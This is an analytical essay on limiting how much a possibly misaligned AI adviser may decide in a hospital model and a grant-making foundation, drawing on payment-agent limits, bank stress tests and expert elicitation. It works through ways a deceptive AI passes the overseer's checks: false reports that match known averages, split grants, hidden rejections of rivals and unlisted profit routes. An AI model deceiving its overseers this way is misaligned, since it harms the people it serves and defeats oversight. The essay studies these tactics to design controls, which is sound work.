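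Another attribute of the patients, such as diet or the timing of their irregular heartbeats, might show who needs the treatment. The hospital knows how common the attribute is but not what it predicts. It gives the attribute to an AI system and asks how the need for treatment varies with it. If the AI reports that at least half the patients in a group need treatment, the hospital treats the whole group.

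The AI is either aligned and reports the truth, or misaligned and wants the hospital to do as badly as possible. Both types know the truth. The misaligned type can lie, but the hospital will check the report against its own data. Fudenberg and Liang call a report *admissible* if it passes two tests:

1. The share of patients with each attribute matches the share the hospital knows.
2. Within each group that the hospital already has data on, such as patients under 40, the reported rates of need average out to the known rate.

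The best case combines an aligned AI with an attribute that is as useful as it could be, while the worst case combines a misaligned AI with whatever true relationship lets it do the most damage.

### How a false report passes the check

Suppose 40% of patients need the treatment, and the hospital gives the AI an attribute that all of those patients have and no others do.

| | Need among the 40% with the attribute | Need among the other 60% | Average need | Whom the hospital treats | Payoff |
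|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True report | 100% | 0% | 40% | The 40%, who all need it | +0.4 |
| False report | 0% | 67% | 40% | The 60%, none of whom need it | −0.6 |

The hospital's data cannot expose the false report because they fix only one number, the average. If a is the rate of need among patients with the attribute and b is the rate among the others, the data require that

0.4·a + 0.6·b = 0.4.

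The truth (a = 1, b = 0) and the lie (a = 0, b = ⅔) both satisfy this equation. A million more records of the same kind would only make the 40% estimate more precise. To tell the two apart, the hospital would need records that show both the attribute and the result of treatment, and if it had many of them, it would have little need for the AI. The treated patients' results would eventually reveal the lie, but too late, because the model covers a single decision.

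The same trick could mislead the foundation. Suppose its past evaluations show that 40% of projects succeed, and the adviser's predictions for this year's applications also average 40%. This match doesn't show that the individual predictions are honest, because the average would be the same if the adviser had swapped the predictions for good and bad projects.

### Limiting the AI to 1% of patients

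Now suppose that only 25% of patients need the treatment, and the hospital gives the AI an attribute that singles out 1% of all patients. To get the other 99% treated, the AI would have to report that at least half of them need it. That would put the overall rate at 49.5% or more, but the hospital knows it is 25%. So the AI can get at most that 1% treated. The hospital's payoff is then +0.01 if all of those patients need treatment and −0.01 if none of them do.

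A hospital that can tolerate more mistakes can let the adviser decide more. If 30% of patients need treatment and the hospital will accept wrongly treating 10%, it can use one attribute that singles out 10% of patients, or several rarer ones that add up to 10%. Each extra percentage point improves the best case and worsens the worst case by the same amount.

This bound does not require estimating what the AI would gain by lying. The misaligned AI in the model wants the hospital to fail, and no other motive could lead it to do more harm. The same limit would apply to an AI whose developer took money from a device manufacturer, whether the payment was $100 or $100 million.

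The hospital does have to control what the AI can affect. The model would not cover an AI that also chose which patients came to the clinic or persuaded the doctors to change their treatment rule.

### When the decision is close

The argument that protected the 99% fails when the hospital is closer to being undecided about treatment. If the share p who need treatment is below one half, an AI with an attribute that singles out a share q can get everyone else treated whenever half of that larger group is no more than p. This happens once

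q ≥ 1 − 2p.

When 40% of patients need treatment, the threshold is 20%. If an attribute singles out 19% of patients, the hospital can lose at most 0.19. If it singles out 21%, the AI can report that just over half of the remaining 79% need treatment. In the worst case, those 79% include all the patients who do not need it, so the hospital treats 60% wrongly and 19% rightly. Its payoff is then −0.41, more than double the worst loss at 19%.

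The table below follows from Fudenberg and Liang's formulas. "Full reliance" describes an attribute that could in principle identify exactly the patients who need treatment.

| Share who need treatment | Largest group the hospital can expose before the trade-off worsens | Best and worst payoff under full reliance | Worst-case loss per unit of best-case gain beyond that group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 25% (full reliance) | +0.25, −0.25 | does not arise |
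| 35% | 30% | +0.35, −0.65 | 7.0 |
| 40% | 20% | +0.40, −0.60 | 2.0 |
| 48% | 4% | +0.48, −0.52 | 1.1 |

The second column falls to zero as the need for treatment approaches one half. The loss risked for each unit of possible gain from going further is largest just above one third, and it falls back towards one for one at the midpoint. At exactly one half, an attribute that singles out 1% of patients lets the AI choose whether the hospital treats the 1% or the 99%. If the hospital treats the 99%, half of all patients could receive a treatment they do not need. The payoff is still only −0.01, because the other 49% benefit and because treating everyone or no one was already worth zero, but this may not reassure a hospital that counts injured patients.

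Something similar can happen at the foundation. Suppose its staff think malaria and crop-breeding projects are about equally good, and each programme has $40 million. The adviser decides ten grants, but it also reports that this year's malaria applicants are unusually weak. If the staff believe this and move the malaria money into crops, the adviser has redirected a fifth of the budget while officially deciding only 1% of it. To limit the adviser's influence to 1%, the staff have to decide the other grants before they see anything it has written.

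### Letting the adviser decide 1% of the budget

Suppose the foundation does this. The adviser decides 1% of the budget, or $2 million in ten average grants, and the staff decide the rest on their own. If a misdirected grant can cost no more than the money in it, the foundation can lose at most $2 million a year, which is within the $4 million it could write off. (If results take years, it still needs the cumulative cap as well.)

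The $2 million cap limits losses only if each grant can lose no more than the money in it. In the hospital model, no patient can count for less than −1, but a grant has no such floor. For example, a $200,000 grant might pay for releasing an imported beetle that eats a troublesome weed. If the beetle then moved on to cassava, it could destroy $30 million of crops, and nobody could undo the release. Ten such grants would expose the foundation to $300 million in losses, while its records would show that the adviser had stayed within the cap.

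The foundation therefore has to limit what the grants are for as well as their size. It might let the adviser decide on grants for bed nets, scholarships and building repairs, but leave medical trials and the release of living things to its staff, however small the grant. It could also pay in instalments. If it split a $200,000 grant into four equal payments and visited the site before each of the last three, it would lose $50,000 on a clinic that doesn't exist. Instalments wouldn't help with the beetle, which might not reach the cassava until after the last payment.

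Rejections are a separate problem. In the hospital example, when most patients don't need the treatment, the fallback is to treat nobody, so an AI that overlooks a patient leaves the hospital no worse off than before. The foundation's fallback is to let its staff spend the money. If their projects bring $3 of benefit per dollar, ten useless grants cost $6 million in lost benefit. A single rejection can cost even more if, for example, an applicant wants $200,000 to develop a cheap diagnostic test that would bring $10 million of benefit. An adviser with the power to turn that application down for good can therefore do $10 million of damage, five times the $2 million limit.

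The foundation can deal with this by letting the adviser approve grants but never reject them. Any application the adviser doesn't approve goes to the staff, who consider it as if the adviser had never seen it. But the staff still have to read every application except the ten the adviser approved, so the adviser saves them almost no work.

### Why a bounded loss does not deter

Even when the $2 million bound holds, it limits only losses, not the developer's gain. If all ten grants paid the developer as well as the start-up grant did, at $25 per dollar, the developer would gain $50 million, which is more than its future fees are worth.

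The foundation could apply worst-case reasoning to the gain as well, by using the highest gain per dollar it can find in place of a probability distribution. If that is $25, and the adviser stays honest for gains up to $2.0 million a year, the cap is

$2.0 million / 25 = $80,000,

which is less than half an average grant. Even that is safe only if no other route pays more, and the foundation can't rule this out for gains that arise outside the grant decision. The worst-case method can therefore give the foundation a usable loss cap, but it will rarely give it a usable deterrence cap.

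### Splitting a large decision into small ones

An adviser can get around a limit on single grants by dividing a large one. If the foundation lets it approve grants of up to $200,000, the adviser could still direct $2 million to one organisation by recommending a $200,000 grant to each of ten subsidiaries.

Companies that let AI agents spend money have the same problem. In September 2025, Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), an open standard for such purchases. The *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* gives the example of a user who asks an agent to buy two concert tickets when they go on sale and to spend no more than $1,000. The user signs a *mandate*, a digital permission that states these conditions, and the agent can then buy the tickets while the user is away.

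AP2's *Payment Mandate* has separate limits for single payments and for total spending. An *amount range* sets the most the agent may spend on one payment. A *budget* sets the most it may spend altogether, and the software checks each request by adding it to everything the agent has already spent under that mandate. The documentation's sample figures are $100.50 for one payment and $1,000 for a budget, which together would allow nine payments of the maximum size but not a tenth. With only the limit on single payments, the agent could make any number of them.

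AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* treats the agent as a potential attacker and requires ordinary, predictable code, not a language model, to check that it stays within these limits. The agent also may not present a second mandate of this kind until it has a receipt showing that the first was rejected, so it cannot use one permission to approve several purchases. For the same reason, the foundation should keep its own running total of the adviser's grants rather than rely on the adviser's count.

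A total can also fail if it covers too little. Dakota, a payments company, lets its customers give an agent a separate budget for each recipient. Each new recipient brings a new budget, so the amount the agent can spend grows without anyone approving a higher total. Dakota therefore requires an overall ceiling before a customer can add a recipient. A foundation with a limit for each charity would need the same rule, since otherwise the ten subsidiaries would each have a separate limit.

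Dakota also counts payments the agent has scheduled but not yet made, and charges each one to the period in which it falls due. The foundation should probably be stricter. If the adviser commits the foundation to $200,000 a year for three years, the full $600,000 is at stake as soon as the adviser makes the commitment, unless the foundation can cancel the later payments.

Tracking total spending takes more work than checking one payment, because the software has to remember earlier payments. FARIGATE, a little-known company that sells a checkpoint for agents' payments, said in its documentation that the product recorded AP2 budgets but did not yet enforce them. One small vendor isn't evidence about the industry, but a foundation that writes a total budget into its rules should find out who would notice if the adviser exceeded it.

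### Many copies of the same adviser

Capping the total for each adviser can also be too narrow. Suppose the foundation runs a separate copy of the AI system in each of its 50 programmes and limits each copy to one $200,000 grant. If the copies share a mistaken belief about how to judge a budget, or a preference for the developer's customers, all 50 may go wrong together and the foundation could lose $10 million.

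Anyone using probabilities would have to estimate how often the copies err together. The worst-case method avoids this by adding up the stakes. The foundation would set one limit on the total stakes of all decisions that depend on the same model, even if it buys the advice from different companies. Advisers with different brand names may be running the same model, so the foundation should ask each company which model it uses.

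No single overseer can enforce a total across several institutions. If 50 foundations each let the same model decide ten grants worth $2 million in total, each can bear its own loss, but $100 million depends on one model's judgment. If most of the money for a small field of research comes from these foundations, one shared error could leave good teams there without funding. Each foundation would see only its own grants and could reasonably conclude that it had been careful.

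### Limits on AI agents in practice

Payment networks have adopted part of this logic. When Visa introduced its system for AI shopping agents, a Visa executive told PYMNTS that the payment credential itself would carry the shopper's limit, such as $500 for a hotel or an airline ticket (*Visa Gives AI Shopping Agents ‘Intelligent Commerce’ Superpowers*). VentureBeat's *Visa launches Intelligent Commerce platform letting AI agents swipe your card* added that shoppers could restrict the agent to certain types of merchant and require it to ask before certain purchases. A Bank of America guide for developers requires each purchase instruction to include an amount above which the payment fails and an expiry time for the permission. Mastercard also attaches the user's limits to the credential, and applies them to recurring payments too.

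Like other loss caps, these limits need no estimate of the developer's gain. They rely on facts that software can check when the agent pays. Mastercard's Verifiable Intent is a record of what the user authorised, meant to help settle disputes. According to *Verifiable Intent*, the project description on Ecosyste.ms, software enforces the amount, payee and merchant, but treats the product's name, brand, colour and size only as background information.

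The limits therefore don't restrict how the agent chooses among the purchases they allow. If several hotels cost less than $500, the agent can choose the one that pays its developer the largest commission. The shopper loses at most $500, which is usually tolerable, and probably never learns that a better room was available. The networks also let the user set the amount, so their rules would give the foundation little help in choosing a cap when the loss could exceed the price.

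Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined 998,481 actions, such as running code or sending a message, by agents that run on its models. About 0.8% appeared irreversible. Of all the actions, about 80% came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way.

Anthropic used its own model, Claude, to classify the actions, and found that Claude often overestimated human involvement. Some of the actions were probably simulations or security tests. The researchers also had to judge each action alone, so they could not see whether a series of harmless steps led to something irreversible.

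Even a perfectly accurate figure of 0.8% would be a poor guide to the worst case, because it measures how many actions are irreversible, not how much damage each could do. Sending an email to a customer counts as irreversible, although most such emails do no harm. If eight actions in every 1,000 are irreversible and each could cost $10 million, the exposure is $80 million even if the other 992 are trivial. A reversible action is also safe only if someone notices in time that it needs reversing. The foundation can cancel the last three instalments of a grant, but if it cannot check the judgment behind the grant, it may never find a reason to cancel them.

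Some of Anthropic's other findings are less reassuring for anyone who wants limits to tighten as stakes rise. People appeared to be involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones. Complex tasks are not always high-stakes, but a worst-case rule would hardly call for less human involvement in them. Users of Anthropic's coding agent also loosened their control with experience. New users let it work without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%, so many had probably moved from approving each step to watching for trouble. That can work for code, which people can run and test. Anthropic noted that it may work less well where checking the output takes as much expertise as producing it, and the foundation's rankings are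 such a case.

### What a low cap costs

The obvious objection to a worst-case cap is that it gives up most of the benefit a good adviser could offer. In the hospital example with 25% of patients in need, a perfect AI with full access would be worth 0.25 per patient. If the cap limits it to 1% of patients, it is worth at most 0.01, so the hospital loses 96% of the possible benefit.

Suppose each dollar an honest adviser allocates achieves 20 cents more than a dollar the staff allocate. The gain would be $40 million a year if the adviser allocated the whole $200 million, but only $400,000 with a 1% cap.

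Whether this is a good bargain depends on how likely the adviser is to be hostile, which the worst-case method was supposed to avoid asking. Suppose a hostile adviser would waste every dollar it controlled, for a loss of $1 per dollar. If α is the probability that the adviser is hostile, relying on it pays on average as long as

(1 − α) × $0.20 > α × $1.00,

or α below one in six. At α = 5%, each dollar left to the adviser gains 14 cents on average. Full reliance would then bring in $28 million a year on average, along with a 5% chance of losing $200 million. The 1% cap brings in $280,000.

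Averages alone never justify a cap between zero and the whole budget. If the average gain per dollar is positive, the foundation should hand over everything, and if it is negative, it should hand over nothing. Fudenberg and Liang find the same pattern when few patients need treatment: a hospital that puts more than half the weight on the worst case should not use the AI at all, and one that puts less than half should rely on it fully. When the decision is closer, there is an intermediate stage. With 40% in need, the hospital should move from full reliance to the 20% group once the worst case has more than a third of the weight, and stop using the AI once it has more than half. The foundation would stop at $2 million or $4 million because it couldn't survive losing much more. In this example, each extra million dollars it could afford to lose would be worth $140,000 a year, which gives it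 some idea of how much to spend on building a reserve.

Anthropic argues that many people already give agents less freedom than the agents could handle. Among its own staff, its coding agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while average human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Anthropic sells the agent, and the example again comes from software, but unnecessary caution does have drawbacks.

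The foundation can recover some of the benefit by making the worst case less bad. Fudenberg and Liang extend their model to a hospital that can choose how informative an attribute might be. When no more than a third of patients need treatment and the hospital gives the worst case a moderate weight, the best attribute can prove that a patient needs treatment but not that a patient doesn't. With 25% in need and equal weight on the best and worst cases, such an attribute would single out about 13% of patients. At least 13% of any group the AI could pick would need the treatment, so even a hostile choice would help a few people. The best payoff is 0.13 and the worst is −0.10, whereas before the possible gain and loss were equal. Some use of the AI remains worthwhile until the worst case has two thirds of the weight.

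For the foundation, this would mean letting the adviser choose only among applications the staff have already found reasonably sound. If even the worst of these would achieve 60% as much as the staff's own choices, a hostile adviser could waste at most 40 cents of each dollar. A foundation that can bear a $4 million loss could then let the adviser allocate $10 million, or 50 grants instead of 20. The staff would have to do the screening, and their 60% figure would itself be a judgment.

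A second objection is that a strict worst-case cap must be zero, because someone can always imagine a small grant leading to catastrophe, such as a scholarship that trains a future terrorist. But the staff could award the same scholarship, so a foundation that applied this rule to everyone would have to stop giving grants. If it applies the rule only to the adviser, it is comparing the adviser's worst case with the staff's average case. A fairer comparison would count only the extra harm that becomes possible when the adviser decides, such as the same mistake made in 50 programmes at once.

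The foundation still has to decide which harms to count. If it includes the beetle's damage to local crops but leaves out the chance that the beetle spreads across a continent, it is judging the second outcome too unlikely to matter, even though its calculation contains no probabilities.

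## Setting the cap by scenarios

In scenario analysis, the foundation writes down specific ways the adviser could gain, estimates the gain from each, and lowers the cap until none would be worthwhile for the adviser. This method doesn't require a probability distribution for the gain or protection against everything anyone can imagine. Banks and insurers set limits in much this way for wars, earthquakes and other events that are too rare for good statistics. Earthquakes are easier to plan for in one respect, because an adviser could deliberately exploit a scenario that the foundation missed.

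### From a story to a limit

The foundation would work through these steps:

1. Name somebody who would profit if the ranking were wrong. The search for evidence has already supplied some names.
2. Describe the route by which wrong advice turns into money for them.
3. Estimate what the route pays, per dollar of grant money or per decision.
4. Estimate the chance that the foundation would ever find out, and how long that would take.
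5. Work out the adviser's yearly gain under the proposed cap, and compare it with the largest gain at which honesty would still pay.
6. If the gain is too large, lower the cap. If no cap would help, take the decision away from the adviser.
7. Repeat the exercise with people who did not write the first list.

Suppose some applicants spend 30% of any grant on the developer's software, and the adviser moves them up the list. If we count all of that spending as profit, the adviser gains 30 cents per misdirected dollar. Suppose also that the foundation discovers one yearly deception in five, after ten years. Honesty then pays for gains up to $2.0 million a year, so the adviser alone can award these applicants at most

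$2.0 million / 0.30 = about $6.7 million

a year, or 33 average grants. Some of these applicants would have won under an honest ranking, and their grants bring the developer nothing extra. The foundation cannot tell which ones they are, so the limit has to cover them all.

The estimated chance of discovery can matter more than the estimated profit. If half of the developer's sales revenue goes on costs, the limit doubles to about $13 million. If a yearly test with paired applications gives the foundation an even chance of exposing the tilt within a year, the developer does better by staying honest unless the tilt would gain it more than $19 million, and the limit rises to about $63 million.

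The rival wants to build a free alternative to the developer's main product. Suppose it asks for $1 million, and the adviser saves the developer $20 million in sales by ranking it just below the cutoff. Nobody ever finds out, so the largest gain at which honesty is still in the developer's financial interest is zero.

The foundation has to remove this decision from the adviser's remit, because a cap limits only the money that the adviser can award, and here the adviser profits by awarding nothing. A cap of $100,000, found by dividing $2.0 million by the gain of $20 per dollar, would not prevent that. The $2.0 million also depends on the assumption that the foundation discovers one deception in five.

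If the staff review the rival's application but the adviser still ranks everything else in the same programme, the adviser can fill the budget with attractive projects before the staff reach the rival's application. To prevent this, the staff could take over the whole programme or set money aside for applications that compete with the developer. Someone other than the adviser has to identify those applications.

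The foundation might instead try to make discovery possible by having outside experts reread rejected applications. A developer whose contract ends after one year loses $38 million in future fees. For the risk of that loss to outweigh a $20 million gain, the experts would need at least a 53% chance of recognising the rejection as dishonest. That seems far too much to expect, given how often honest reviewers disagree about a single application.

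An adviser can also use several routes in the same year. Grants to the developer's customers at the $6.7 million limit use up the whole permitted gain of $2.0 million. If another route pays $500,000 a year, the limit on those grants falls to $5 million.

### Why other people should write a second list

Suppose a former programme officer from another charity joins the exercise. She notices that the adviser also drafts the reporting conditions for each grant, and could recommend a format that only the developer's software produces. If each of the 1,000 grantees then spent $5,000 on that software, the developer would gain $5 million a year without any change to the ranking. A cap on the number of grants the adviser decides would not prevent this, but the staff can write the conditions themselves at very little cost.

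The overlap between two lists gives a rough idea of how many routes both have missed. Biologists estimate fish populations the same way, by marking the fish in one catch and counting how many marked fish appear in a second. Suppose the staff list 12 routes and the outsiders, working separately, list ten, including six that the staff also found. The staff found 60% of the outsiders' routes. If they found 60% of all routes, there are 12/0.6 = 20. The two lists together contain 16, so both groups would have missed four.

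This estimate assumes that every route is equally easy to think of. Some are probably hard for everybody, in which case more than four are missing.

### Starting from the disaster

In *reverse stress testing*, a group starts with a ruinous result and works back to what could produce it, because if it started with causes, it might never get beyond the familiar ones.

The European Central Bank ran such a test with 110 banks in 2026, according to its *Geopolitical risk reverse stress test of euro area banks* (2026). It told each bank to suppose that its Common Equity Tier 1 ratio, which is core capital as a percentage of risk-weighted assets, had fallen by three percentage points. For a bank with €100 billion of risk-weighted assets, that means losing about €3 billion. Each bank then had to design a geopolitical scenario that would cause the fall.

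The supervisor does not need a measured distribution, because it chooses the size of the loss beforehand. In an ordinary stress test, every bank faces the same scenario, and the supervisor measures the effect on each bank's capital. The ECB was more interested here in how well banks could analyse the ways geopolitical risk might affect their business.

*Reverse Stress Testing*, from Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), also requires a decision. A bank must identify circumstances that would make its business plan unviable and assess how likely they are. If the risk is unacceptably high, the bank must prevent or reduce it. The PRA adds that a business may fail well before its financial resources run out. A foundation could similarly lose its main donor over a scandal involving only $1 million.

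For a deterrence cap, the ruinous result is a gain so large that dismissal cannot deter the adviser. Under the basic rule, any gain above $38 million outweighs the loss from dismissal, even if the foundation always discovers the truth after one year. The foundation can therefore ask its staff what advice would bring the developer $38 million.

| Route | Gain per dollar | What it takes to gain $38 million |
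|---|---|---|
| Grants to the developer's customers | $0.30 | $127 million, or about 630 average grants |
| Grants to start-ups in which the developer holds shares | $25 | $1.5 million, or about eight average grants |
| Rejections of rivals' proposals | $20 | Two proposals of $1 million each |

The staff would surely notice if 630 grants went to one company's customers. They could easily overlook eight grants to start-ups or two rejections, so those decisions deserve most of their attention. The staff can reach this conclusion without estimating how likely any of these schemes is.

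### How Lloyd's limits losses from disasters

Lloyd's of London is a market in which groups of insurers, called syndicates, insure large and unusual risks. It keeps a list of imagined events to test whether the syndicates could pay the resulting claims. Lloyd's *Realistic Disaster Scenarios (RDS)* requires every syndicate to estimate its losses from the compulsory events, which include a Florida windstorm, a Californian earthquake, a UK flood and a terrorist attack. Lloyd's adds up these losses across the market. Each syndicate must also define two events of its own that the other scenarios miss. Syndicates report on more specialised events, such as an aviation collision, only if the estimated loss exceeds a threshold.

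Lloyd's *2027 Capital & Planning Catastrophe Risk* (2026) applies limits to these estimates. Before reinsurance, a scenario may cost a syndicate no more than 80% of the sum of its required capital and forecast profit. After reinsurance has paid out, the limit is 30%. If capital and profit total £200 million, the syndicate may lose at most £60 million after reinsurance. If the Florida windstorm would still cost it £90 million after reinsurance, it has to buy more reinsurance or insure fewer buildings in Florida.

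The syndicate's figure is what it would owe after one specified storm. The calculation doesn't include the storm's probability, though someone had to decide how strong a storm to specify. Lloyd's wants a realistic forecast of the largest loss a syndicate anticipates, which it explicitly distinguishes from an absolute maximum. It also has a separate limit based on probabilities. For syndicates with their own models, the loss at the one-in-500-year level may not exceed 135% of the loss at the one-in-200-year level.

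The foundation could copy the fixed list, the two events that each syndicate adds and the rule that turns a loss into a limit. The calculation would be harder, because an insurer can look up in its contracts what it has promised to pay after a storm, while the foundation has no contract to consult for what the developer gains when a rival's product never appears.

The list also needs regular additions. The Lloyd's Market Association reported in January 2026 that one of its panels had reviewed progress on new scenarios, including a limited war in the South China Sea and a "doom loop" in credit markets. A foundation that wrote its list in January should add a scenario if the developer buys a seed company in March, rather than wait for the next annual review.

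### What banks do when they have too little data

The Basel Committee withdrew banks' own models for operational risk, but it still lets banks with permission model *market risk*, the risk that prices and interest rates move against them. The Committee's *Internal models approach* requires a bank to calculate its expected shortfall at the 97.5% level, using data from a period of market stress. If a price or rate has too little data for this calculation, the bank has to design a stress scenario and hold capital against the loss it would cause.

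The scenario must be at least as cautious as the 97.5% standard. This is slightly odd, since the bank lacks the data to model that percentile properly, so a good deal must depend on the supervisor's judgment. If the bank cannot produce a scenario the supervisor will accept, it must use the maximum possible loss.

The foundation could adopt this as its default. If the developer provides audited sales records showing that customers spend 30% of their grants on its software, the foundation uses 30 cents per dollar and allows $6.7 million. Without good records, it assumes that the whole grant goes to the developer and allows $2.0 million. This gives the developer a reason to provide good records. For start-up grants, the default would set the cap at zero because a share price has no maximum, so the staff would make those decisions.

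Some of the Basel rules would be too generous for the foundation. For example, a bank may combine the charges for certain company-specific risks as if they were unrelated, provided it shows its supervisor that this is appropriate. The total is then smaller than a simple sum, because unrelated losses rarely all reach their worst at once. But a single adviser can choose to use every route together, so the foundation should add up the full amounts.

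### Asking experts for the missing figures

Someone still has to supply the $20 million figure in the rival scenario, because nobody trades the right to have a rival's application rejected. *The ECB’s geopolitical stress test needs a price* (Grünbichler, 2026) makes a similar complaint about banks: the right price for insurance against geopolitical losses could come only from a market, and no such market exists.

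*Expert elicitation* is a set of methods for collecting such judgments with less distortion than an ordinary meeting. In the Delphi method, experts answer separately, an organiser shows them one another's answers without names, and they then revise their own. The anonymity makes it easier to disagree with a senior colleague. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) traces the method to the 1960s and lists its main principles as repeated rounds, anonymous feedback and controlled interaction.

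Researchers have begun to use these methods for risks from AI. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) describes a two-round study of how much AI systems might help criminals. Experts estimated how the parts of a risk calculation would change as AI systems succeeded at harder test tasks. The researchers asked each expert for the lowest and highest plausible values as well as a best guess, because earlier work suggests that this reduces overconfidence.

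Collecting estimates from experts this way is slow. One of the models, for ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies, had ten uncertain factors and five levels of AI ability, so each expert had to give 50 estimates, each with a range and reasons. Two rounds took weeks or months. A foundation with a dozen scenarios would probably have to use this method only for the few figures that could change its decision.

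Language models could answer faster, and *Scalable Delphi* examines using them this way. But it cites an earlier study in which models' ratings of scenarios correlated only moderately with people's and had a positive bias. The foundation would have another worry if the model on the panel resembled the adviser.

Suppose five experts estimate what the rival's rejection is worth to the developer, and answer $2 million, $5 million, $20 million, $30 million and $90 million. The median is $20 million, the ordinary average is about $29 million, and the geometric mean, which gives less weight to very large answers, is $14 million. If discovery would come after one year, the foundation would need a 53% chance of discovery to deter the rejection using the median, 77% using the ordinary average, and 37% using the geometric mean. If the $90 million estimate is right, even certain discovery would not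 deter it.

The reasons behind such a spread can be more useful than any average. The expert who said $90 million may have realised that a free product would also end the developer's support contracts. Once the others read this, they may raise their estimates. But experts may also move towards the middle simply because everyone else is there, and the organiser can't easily tell whether they were persuaded or just conforming.

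### Scoring the experts

In 1991 the risk analyst Roger Cooke published a method for giving more weight to experts who judge their own uncertainty well. Alongside the real questions, the organiser asks some whose answers the organiser knows but the experts don't. For each question an expert gives a low, a middle and a high value. The true answer should fall below the low value 5% of the time, between the low and middle values 45% of the time, between the middle and high values 45% of the time, and above the high value 5% of the time.

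Here are two invented experts who answered ten such questions:

| | Truth below low value | Between low and middle | Between middle and high | Above high value | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected | 0.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0.5 | |
| Ana | 1 | 4 | 5 | 0 | 0.68 |
| Ben | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 0.002 |

To get the score, the organiser first computes

2n × Σ s·ln(s/p),

where n is the number of questions, s is the share of answers in each band and p is the expected share. This measures how far an expert's results are from the ideal, and comes to 1.5 for Ana and 15.0 for Ben. The calibration score is approximately the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance, from a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. Ben's ranges were much too narrow, since six of the ten answers fell outside them.

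An expert could score well on calibration by always giving very wide ranges. Cooke therefore multiplies the calibration score by an information score, which is higher for narrower ranges. An expert with very poor calibration gets no weight. Even if Ben's information score were twice Ana's, his weight would be about half a percent of hers. If Ana's best estimate for the rival scenario is $20 million and Ben's is $3 million, the foundation's estimate would stay close to $20 million.

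The foundation could test experts with many questions about gains that somebody has observed, such as how much last year's grantees spent with the developer or how far a company's shares rose after a grant announcement. But an expert who estimates these gains well may be no better than anyone else at estimating gains the developer has tried to hide, and the foundation can't test this because it has no known answers to compare with the estimates.

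### Grading harm that nobody has observed

Sometimes experts can rank consequences without putting a dollar value on them. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) studied whether AI systems repeat a doctor's dangerous suggestions. They wrote 259 faulty next steps that an inexperienced doctor might propose in 61 published medical cases. No patient received any of them, so there were no outcomes to measure.

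Experienced clinicians graded each step on a World Health Organization scale: none, mild, moderate, severe or death. A grade of death meant that the step would, more likely than not, cause death or bring it forward in the short term. A second clinician independently graded 114 of the steps and agreed with the first on 89, or 78.1%. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.716. It rose to 0.805 or 0.881, depending on the weights, when small disagreements counted for less than large ones, so most disagreements must have been between neighbouring grades. Lopez and colleagues settled disagreements by taking the more severe grade.

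An overall error rate would have hidden how the results varied with severity. Of the 21 model configurations tested, 14 repeated a smaller share of the harmful steps as the severity increased. GPT-4o, an older model, still repeated 78% of the steps in the death category.

The foundation could grade bad recommendations in the same way and leave decisions to its staff where a bad recommendation would get a severe grade. Two people should grade each recommendation. In the clinical study, only one clinician graded 145 of the steps. If a second clinician had disagreed as often as on the steps that were graded twice, they would have disputed about 32 of those grades and raised some of them.

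Agreement between graders does not prove that they are right, since both may have learned the same mistaken rule. The clinicians also had the full case record, including the correct diagnosis, whereas the foundation's graders would not know which project was best. The grades measure harm to the patient, which corresponds to the overseer's loss, so they can support a loss cap. But a rejection that the graders consider mild might still be worth $20 million to the developer.

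### Routes that nobody lists

The method's main weakness is that the adviser may be better at finding ways to benefit the developer than the people who write the scenarios. It has read all 1,000 applications and can compare them in ways that programme officers don't have time to. Suppose it recommends a survey of rural clinics and, in another programme, a project to digitise pharmacy records. Neither applicant buys the developer's software or competes with the developer. But both will publish their data, and the two datasets together let the developer build a product worth $10 million. The staff never consider the two grants together, and neither appears in any scenario.

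Scenario writers can miss important events even when nobody is trying to outwit them. Pielichata (2026) reported in *Crisis?* that some banks in the ECB exercise had focused mainly on tariffs. According to the article's headline, the test failed "to see Strait", apparently a reference to the Strait of Hormuz. Lloyd's values scenarios in its research more for helping people think creatively about plausible futures than for predicting particular outcomes.

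The PRA's *Internal model approach* (2023) includes a separate amount for "risks not in model" in a bank's market-risk requirement. The foundation could likewise keep half of the $2.0 million in reserve for routes it has not listed, which would reduce the limit on grants to the developer's customers from $6.7 million to $3.3 million. But it has no evidence that half is enough, and the $10 million dataset scheme would exceed any reserve it could set.

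Practice with unfamiliar events may help people react faster. In May 2026 the PRA held what the LMA described as a live "fire drill" for insurers, sending them new scenario events over three weeks to see how prepared they were and how they responded. An outside group could run a similar drill for the foundation, for example by announcing that the developer has bought a seed company and watching whether anyone reopens the crop-breeding grants. The drill would cover only events the outside group could imagine, and in real life somebody would still have to hear about the purchase. A second AI system might think of more events, but then the foundation would be relying on another adviser it cannot check.

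An incomplete list can still show that a cap is too high. Suppose a manager wants the adviser to decide $50 million of grants a year. If the adviser could send all of it to the developer's customers, the developer would gain $15 million, far more than the permitted $2.0 million. Unlisted routes only give the adviser more ways to profit, so they cannot make this cap acceptable. For the same reason, the $6.7 million limit is the most the foundation should allow for these grants under its assumptions, and the right figure may be much lower.

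This argument works only if the adviser could carry out the scheme. If the developer's customers apply for a total of just $3 million a year, the adviser cannot send them $50 million. Its gain from this route is at most $900,000, and the scenario gives no reason to reject the manager's proposal. The foundation should check how much those customers apply for before it lowers the cap.

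## Can a cap hold when the gain is unknown?

A critic of deterrence caps could argue that an overseer can be sure a cap will deter misconduct only if it knows an upper bound on the adviser's gain from that misconduct. Some gains arise outside the decision, where the overseer cannot see them, so it has no such bound. On this argument, no overseer can be sure that any cap above zero will deter.

The first premise holds for an overseer that wants certainty and relies on deterrence alone. An overseer that will accept a 99% chance of deterring deception needs only a probability distribution over the gain, although the foundation had very little evidence for the one it used. And if an overseer can make deception impossible, it doesn't need to know how much the adviser would gain from it. For example, when the staff decide a grant before they see the ranking, the adviser can't influence that grant.

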